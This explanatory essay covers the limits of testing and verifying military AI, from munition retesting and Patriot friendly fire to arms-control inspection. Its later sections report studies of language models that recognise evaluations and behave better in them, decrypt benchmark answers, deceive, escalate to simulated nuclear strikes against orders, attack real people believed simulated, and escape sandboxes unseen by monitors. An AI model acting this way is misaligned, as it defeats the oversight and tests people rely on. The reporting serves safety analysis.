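Automation could make retesting quicker, but retesting would still be needed. In *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma*, Schmidt and Guertin (2026), both former heads of the Pentagon's operational test office, recommend that every change to a weapon's code automatically start regression tests and security scans. They would first give updates to users in a controlled trial, with a quick way to roll back. They also suggest that AI could write test cases and run large simulations overnight, so people can examine any problems in the morning.

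Manual 5000.101 requires as much automation as possible, and guidance from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering calls for testing and certification bodies to share and reuse results. Reuse saves time only if the result applies to the new version. After the snow update, the code analysis still applied, but the old recogniser's scores did not.

Schmidt and Guertin warn that the tools for automating realistic tests are still immature, and that the Pentagon should not replace experienced testers before those tools work. They cite the simulator for the F-35 fighter, whose developers underestimated the task, abandoned their first design and started again. The simulator eventually became very good, but by the time it was ready, manufacturers had built more than 1,000 of the aircraft, and faults were more expensive to fix. They also argue that rushing can slow adoption,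 because soldiers may avoid a weapon they do not trust.

Much of the munition's retesting could fit into a month. A computer that processes 20 images a second would finish 10,000 in under ten minutes. The simulated missions would take about four days, and testing 299 stop orders on a bench would take about five hours. People would need longer to label new winter images, and live flights would have to wait for snow. If the snow update arrived in July, a 30-day deadline would probably pass before testers could fly it in snow, so officials could approve it only for the old envelope.

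## What testing and certification cannot verify

A programme office can fill some gaps in the evidence with time and money, for example by waiting for winter and paying for live flights in snow. Other gaps would remain on any budget because nobody has yet developed a reliable test, because the question officials want to settle has no agreed answer, or because the answer depends on future events.

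### Situations that no test resembled

Even a large random sample supports claims only about the population it came from. Suppose a river floods the area where a munition is set to search for targets, and rescuers arrive in tracked amphibious carriers. If no test included such vehicles, the results cannot show what share of them the munition would wrongly flag as targets, which could be anywhere from none to all.

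If a share *u* of civilian vehicles are of kinds that no test included, the overall rate of wrong flags is

(1 − *u*)*f* + *ug*,

where *f* is the rate for familiar kinds and *g* is the unknown rate for the others. With *f* at the 0.1% limit and *u* at 1%, the overall rate could be as high as about 1.1%.

Testers can estimate *u* with a method that the statistician I. J. Good credited to Alan Turing. They film a random sample of traffic and count the kinds of vehicle that appear exactly once. If 30 of 10,000 filmed vehicles are each the only one of their kind, the chance that the next vehicle is of a new kind is about 0.3%. The estimate applies only to traffic like the sample, so testers can't rely on it when a flood changes the traffic.

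Filming more traffic costs money and reduces *u*, but it cannot remove this limit entirely because nobody can film conditions that do not exist yet. The operating envelope offsets some of the limit by forbidding use in conditions that people can recognise as different, such as a flood. The munition can also abandon its attack whenever an image looks unfamiliar, though this means it will fail to attack some tanks. An air defence system has no such safe default, because an incoming missile may hit if the system does not fire.

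### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. Engineers wrote the rules it used to classify objects on its radar, so it was not a learned system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it killed three aircrew when it shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado on the night of 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, according to The Register (2004).

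The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, investigated Patriot's performance in the war. According to the public summary of its report, one aircraft was classified as a missile that homes on radar and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

Patriot did well at its main task, engaging all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory put friendly fire at 18% of Patriot's engagements, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft out of 11 engagements. A test report that counted only intercepted missiles would have shown an almost perfect record.

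The board identified three shortfalls. The first was in the equipment that identifies friendly aircraft by exchanging coded radio signals. It performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that those earlier findings hadn't led to repairs.

The second shortfall was that air defence systems did not reliably share data, so a battery could be "very much alone", with little besides its own radar to check a classification against.

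The third was a mismatch between Patriot and the war in Iraq. The system operated largely automatically, and its crews had learned to trust the software, which would make sense under a heavy missile attack. But the war involved only nine missile engagements, among 41,000 allied flights.

The public summary does not describe Patriot's test programme, but the third shortfall suggests that earlier evaluation had missed, or given too little weight to, conditions with few missiles and thousands of friendly aircraft. The board estimated that Patriot units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If they did so 2 million times, an error rate of one in a million would be enough to produce two shootdowns. Demonstrating a rate that low would take about 3 million trials without an error, so cost also limited what testing could verify.

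The board recommended giving operators more control and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. A corridor can protect a pilot even if the identification equipment and the classification software both fail. A ban on using the munition near evacuation routes would offer similar protection.

### An enemy who studies the weapon

An error rate is an average over many cases, but an enemy can choose the worst case. Suppose 1 in 5,000 paint patterns makes the recogniser miss a tank. Testers who chose patterns at random would measure a miss rate of 0.02% from this cause. An enemy who captured a munition and ran its recogniser at 20 images a second could try 5,000 patterns in about four minutes. If one of them worked on real vehicles, the enemy could paint it on every tank, and the miss rate could approach 100%.

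Every munition with the same version of the model has the same weakness. If an army has 400 of them, one pattern could defeat all 400, whereas human gunners would probably not all make the same mistake.

Testing can't remove this limit, because the enemy acts after the tests are over. But a red team can run the same search first, with full access to the model, and the developer can fix the weaknesses it finds. A recogniser that the team can fool in two days is a worse choice than one that takes two months, although an enemy might need more or less time than the team did.

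The army could also issue three differently trained recognisers, so that one pattern would be less likely to defeat them all. Testers would then have to test three models and retest them after every update.

### Several AI systems interacting

Twenty systems that exchange data form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. If testing each pair took one day on the range, testing the pairs alone would take more than six months.

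Faults can arise even when every system meets its own requirements. Suppose a reconnaissance drone reports a bus as a possible armoured vehicle. Planning software sends a munition there and lowers the munition's threshold for flagging a target from 0.50 to 0.40, because the drone has already reported one at that location. The munition's recogniser scores the bus at 0.45, so the munition attacks. The planning software records the attack as confirmation of the drone's report and sends two more munitions.

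Fujimoto and Benz (2026) warn in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that military models working together could produce cascading failures of this kind. When one army owns the systems, testing for these failures is limited mainly by cost and current methods. Large simulations can find some of these loops, and engineers can prevent others by design. They could stop the munition from changing its threshold because of another system's report, or limit attacks to one every two minutes so that an operator has time to notice a pattern.

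Testing cannot verify, even in principle, how systems on opposite sides will interact, because no enemy will lend its software for a joint test. Two opposing autonomous patrol boats might each respond to an approaching vessel by moving closer, and reach firing range before either crew understood why. Fujimoto and Benz cite an argument that such an accident would be hard to defuse if the other side took it for an attack. The system's owner might be unable to explain what the model had done or promise that it would not happen again.

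### Judgements without an agreed answer

A test needs a correct answer to compare with the system's output, but experts may not agree on whether a strike is proportionate. Suppose ten military lawyers judge 100 invented strikes. At least nine agree on 60 of the cases, and they split evenly on 15. Testers can score a planning model on the 60, but on the 15 any answer will match half the lawyers. Asking 100 lawyers would measure the disagreement more precisely without resolving it.

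This is a limit in principle, but testers can still examine parts of the judgement. They can describe the same strike in different words, or change the nationality of the civilians, and check that the model's advice stays the same. They can leave out an important fact, such as the number of people in a building, and see whether the model asks for it. They can also check whether it refers the 15 disputed cases to a human.

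Testers can also measure whether a system understands its orders. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) proposes "interpretive alignment testing" for military AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks in several steps. A panel of operators writes typical instructions, such as to redirect surveillance or to authorise or abort an attack. Evaluators then compare the agent's interpretation with what the operators meant, including when someone has manipulated the context, and give a score between 0 and 1.

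An agent ordered to "wait until the convoy clears the village" has misread the order if it attacks when the first truck leaves and nine are still in the village. The test is useful because it would catch this mistake, but an agent could also score a perfect 1 by correctly understanding an unlawful order.

### Operators under fear and fatigue

Testers can reproduce some fatigue by keeping a crew awake for 24 hours before an exercise. Weeks of broken sleep are harder to justify for a test, and it would be wrong to make soldiers believe they are about to die. These limits come from cost and ethics, so better instruments would not remove them.

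A missile that homes on radar flies towards the Patriot battery itself, so a crew that waits to be certain may be risking its own life. According to MIT Technology Review, the crews saw the computers' conclusions as icons on a screen. A missile icon gives a frightened operator little reason to suspect that the object is an aircraft.

Skills can also fade over years. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything in the air had weakened. An operational test with a freshly trained crew would not show this decline.

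Good performance under pressure may also look like disobedience. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system reported five American nuclear missiles, one after another. Fujimoto and Benz recount that the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, broke procedure and reported a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on clouds for missiles. Petrov would have failed a test that graded officers on following procedure, although another officer who trusted his own intuition might have dismissed a real attack.

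Testers can partly offset this limit by assuming that soldiers will be slower in combat than in trials. The army could also reverse the default, so that the munition breaks off unless the operator confirms the target. An operator who froze or was distracted would then let a tank escape instead of letting the munition attack the wrong target. But the army would lose some attacks whenever the enemy jammed the radio, and the operator could still confirm a wrong target.

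### Generative and reinforcement-learned systems

The limits described so far apply to a recogniser that labels every image, and testers can check those labels. Generative AI and reinforcement learning are harder to test, and the Department of Defense's Manual 5000.101 excludes both. In December 2024 the department planned to update the manual once test procedures for them had matured, but it is unclear whether the department has done so.

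A language model can answer one request in many acceptable ways. If an officer asks for three ways to stop a convoy, the model might write 400 words, then a different 400 words when the officer rephrases or repeats the request. Either a person must grade each answer, which is slow, or a second model must, which introduces its own errors. Errors also accumulate when a model works in steps. If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, a 50-step task has a 39% chance of containing at least one.

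Rare extreme answers are a particular problem for testing. Fujimoto and Benz describe an experiment by Rivera and colleagues, who put five language models in charge of countries in simulated crises. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all five models showed some escalation, occasionally without warning, and most of them launched violent or nuclear attacks in a few runs. Xu and colleagues later tested 12 newer models and found that they could deceive without being asked to and launch nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Stronger reasoning ability did not prevent either.

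The two experiments show that a model's average behaviour can look acceptable while its worst behaviour is catastrophic. They used role-played crises and models that are several generations old, so they do not measure how often a current system would do the same.

A program trained by reinforcement learning may learn to earn rewards in ways its designers did not intend. If a munition's search program earned a point for every second it kept an armoured vehicle in view, it might learn to watch one parked tank for 30 minutes and never attack. Testers would notice that quickly, but they might miss a program that had learned to depend on an error in its simulator.

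Recorded video is of little use for testing a program that chooses its own route. Testers have to run whole missions, so each trial costs more than checking a photograph.

This limit comes mostly from current methods, which may improve. Until they do, an owner can restrict these systems to tasks where people have time to check the output, or add a simple monitor. The monitor could keep a learned search program within set bounds, but it could not judge a 400-word attack plan.

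### Models that recognise tests

Language models can also notice signs that they are in a test. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests advanced models before their release. Its December report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

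One of the institute's tests used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. The model considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). This does not show that the model concluded it was being evaluated, and even that conclusion would not prove that it changed its behaviour. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of evaluations to nearly the American level within a few months.

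A test score can be invalid if the model recognises the test. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which a model that was supposed to search the web for obscure facts instead worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers.

The effect on safety is less clear. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models at OpenAI in safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but describing what the evaluation measured changed the results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

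*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment with a more worrying result. peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempted it to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% after peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line lowered the previous version's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the work as tentative, and the result may not contradict Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

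Anthropic reported that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked the model's awareness of being tested to a specific choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gave little indication of whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much.

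Mistaking a real situation for a test can be more dangerous than the reverse. During a security test in July, Mythos 5 attempted a cyberattack on real people unconnected to the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results.

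The findings matter for language models that rank targets, draft plans or direct other systems. They do not suggest that the munition's recogniser can detect a test, because it only labels images and has no model of why it is shown them. Military exercises contain many clues that they are not real operations, such as invented countries, tidy scenarios and messages marked "exercise". If a planning model took shortcuts in 7% of exercises and 34% of real operations, running 10,000 more exercises would only give a more precise estimate of the 7%. The evidence does not show that any military system behaves this way, but a good exercise score alone cannot rule it out.

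Current test methods cannot establish whether a model will behave in a real war as it does in a test. Testers can run pairs of scenarios that differ only in the clues that suggest a test, or replay requests from past operations with the original names and typing errors. When a model first enters service, it could make recommendations that nobody acts on, so that analysts can compare them with its behaviour in exercises. The most dependable safeguard is to withhold powers that the model does not need. If it cannot launch a weapon, it matters less whether it treats a war as real.

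Monitoring also helps, though less than it used to. AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技. The tested version had its safeguards switched off, and the 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

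### Verification between states

All these difficulties grow when one state has to check another's weapons. *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*, a June 2026 Help Net Security article, summarises the paper by Fujimoto and Benz of Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States, which contrasts AI with the inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the similar-looking SS-25, and inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons from their warheads. A model's weights have no comparable measurable property that shows what the model will do, and attempts to read its reasoning from the weights do not yet give conclusive evidence.

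The nuclear precedent is incomplete. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) notes that treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly verified the dismantling of missiles and bombers rather than warheads. Researchers are still developing ways to verify a warhead without revealing its secret design. A recogniser poses the same dilemma, because an inspector who gets a copy can search it for patterns that fool it.

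Software is also much easier to change than a missile, and an inspection cannot establish, even in principle, what software will be installed in a war. Suppose inspectors confirm that all 400 munitions in a depot carry the approved recogniser and a setting that permits attacks only on armoured vehicles. After they leave, one technician working at two minutes per munition could change the setting to "all vehicles" on all of them in about 13 hours.

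A state could also cheat by training its model to behave well whenever it detects an inspection, without changing anything afterward. Help Net Security compares this to malware that stays inactive in a sandbox and acts only on a real target.

Fujimoto and Benz propose research into how states could agree to share parts of a system, such as weights, code, training data or logs, under rules that protect secrets. Several parties would check the claims, so that no state would be vouching only for itself. This could work for a few agreed facts, but logs can be incomplete, and no state is likely to hand over the weights of a weapon it expects to use.

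A second proposal is to monitor computing power, which is physical and measurable. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that computing power is more closely tied to specific risks in military AI than in AI generally, and they want researchers to test this. Monitoring might reveal a state training a very large planning model, but it would probably miss a small recogniser that a developer could train on a few ordinary computers, or a civilian model that an army adapts with little extra training.

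The third is hardware that resists tampering. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one design. Engineers seal an AI chip in an enclosure with a second processor, which monitors all data entering or leaving the chip. This processor can sign a statement about what the chip is running without revealing the model. Opening the enclosure erases the secret key needed to produce a valid signature.

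In the munition, such a processor might confirm that the approved recogniser and settings were loaded. Petrie and colleagues call this kind of use more speculative than use in data centres. They consider it "a very difficult problem" to stop the owner from swapping the chip for an ordinary one when a conflict begins. They also consider it an open problem to design evaluations that a state cannot defeat by training its model to underperform. The hardware could prove which model was tested, but not that the model would behave the same way afterwards.

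The design can also require regular updates, for example every three months, and block a chip that misses one. That would make violations harder to sustain. But an army would hesitate to depend on a weapon that might stop working because a foreign government refused to approve an update.

Politics adds to the technical problems. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. Fujimoto and Benz acknowledge the objection that openness can expose weaknesses to an enemy. They also discuss the Biological Weapons Convention, which still has no formal verification system after decades of negotiation. In biology, as in AI, many companies and laboratories have the relevant skills, and the same research serves civilian and military purposes.

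The Biological Weapons Convention exists without a working verification system, although this gives states less reason to trust one another's compliance. Help Net Security is therefore too strict in concluding that any agreement requires working verification. Fujimoto and Benz also point to confidence-building measures, which promote openness rather than set limits. States could describe their test procedures, announce large trials of autonomous weapons, and agree in advance how to contact one another after an accident.

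States could also limit what inspectors can count or measure. For the munition, the options might compare like this:

| Limit | How inspectors check it | How soon the owner could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Number of munitions | Count them | Months, to build more |
| Size of the warhead | Weigh it | Weeks, to redesign and fit a larger one |
| Flight time | Measure the battery and the power the motor uses | Days, to fit larger batteries |
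| Permitted targets | Read the software settings | Minutes |

A munition with power for only 30 minutes at 100 km/h cannot travel more than about 50 km in still air, whatever its software does. A limit on flight time would keep the munition away from distant cities, but it would also prevent lawful attacks on distant tanks and would not protect a bus 10 km from the launcher.
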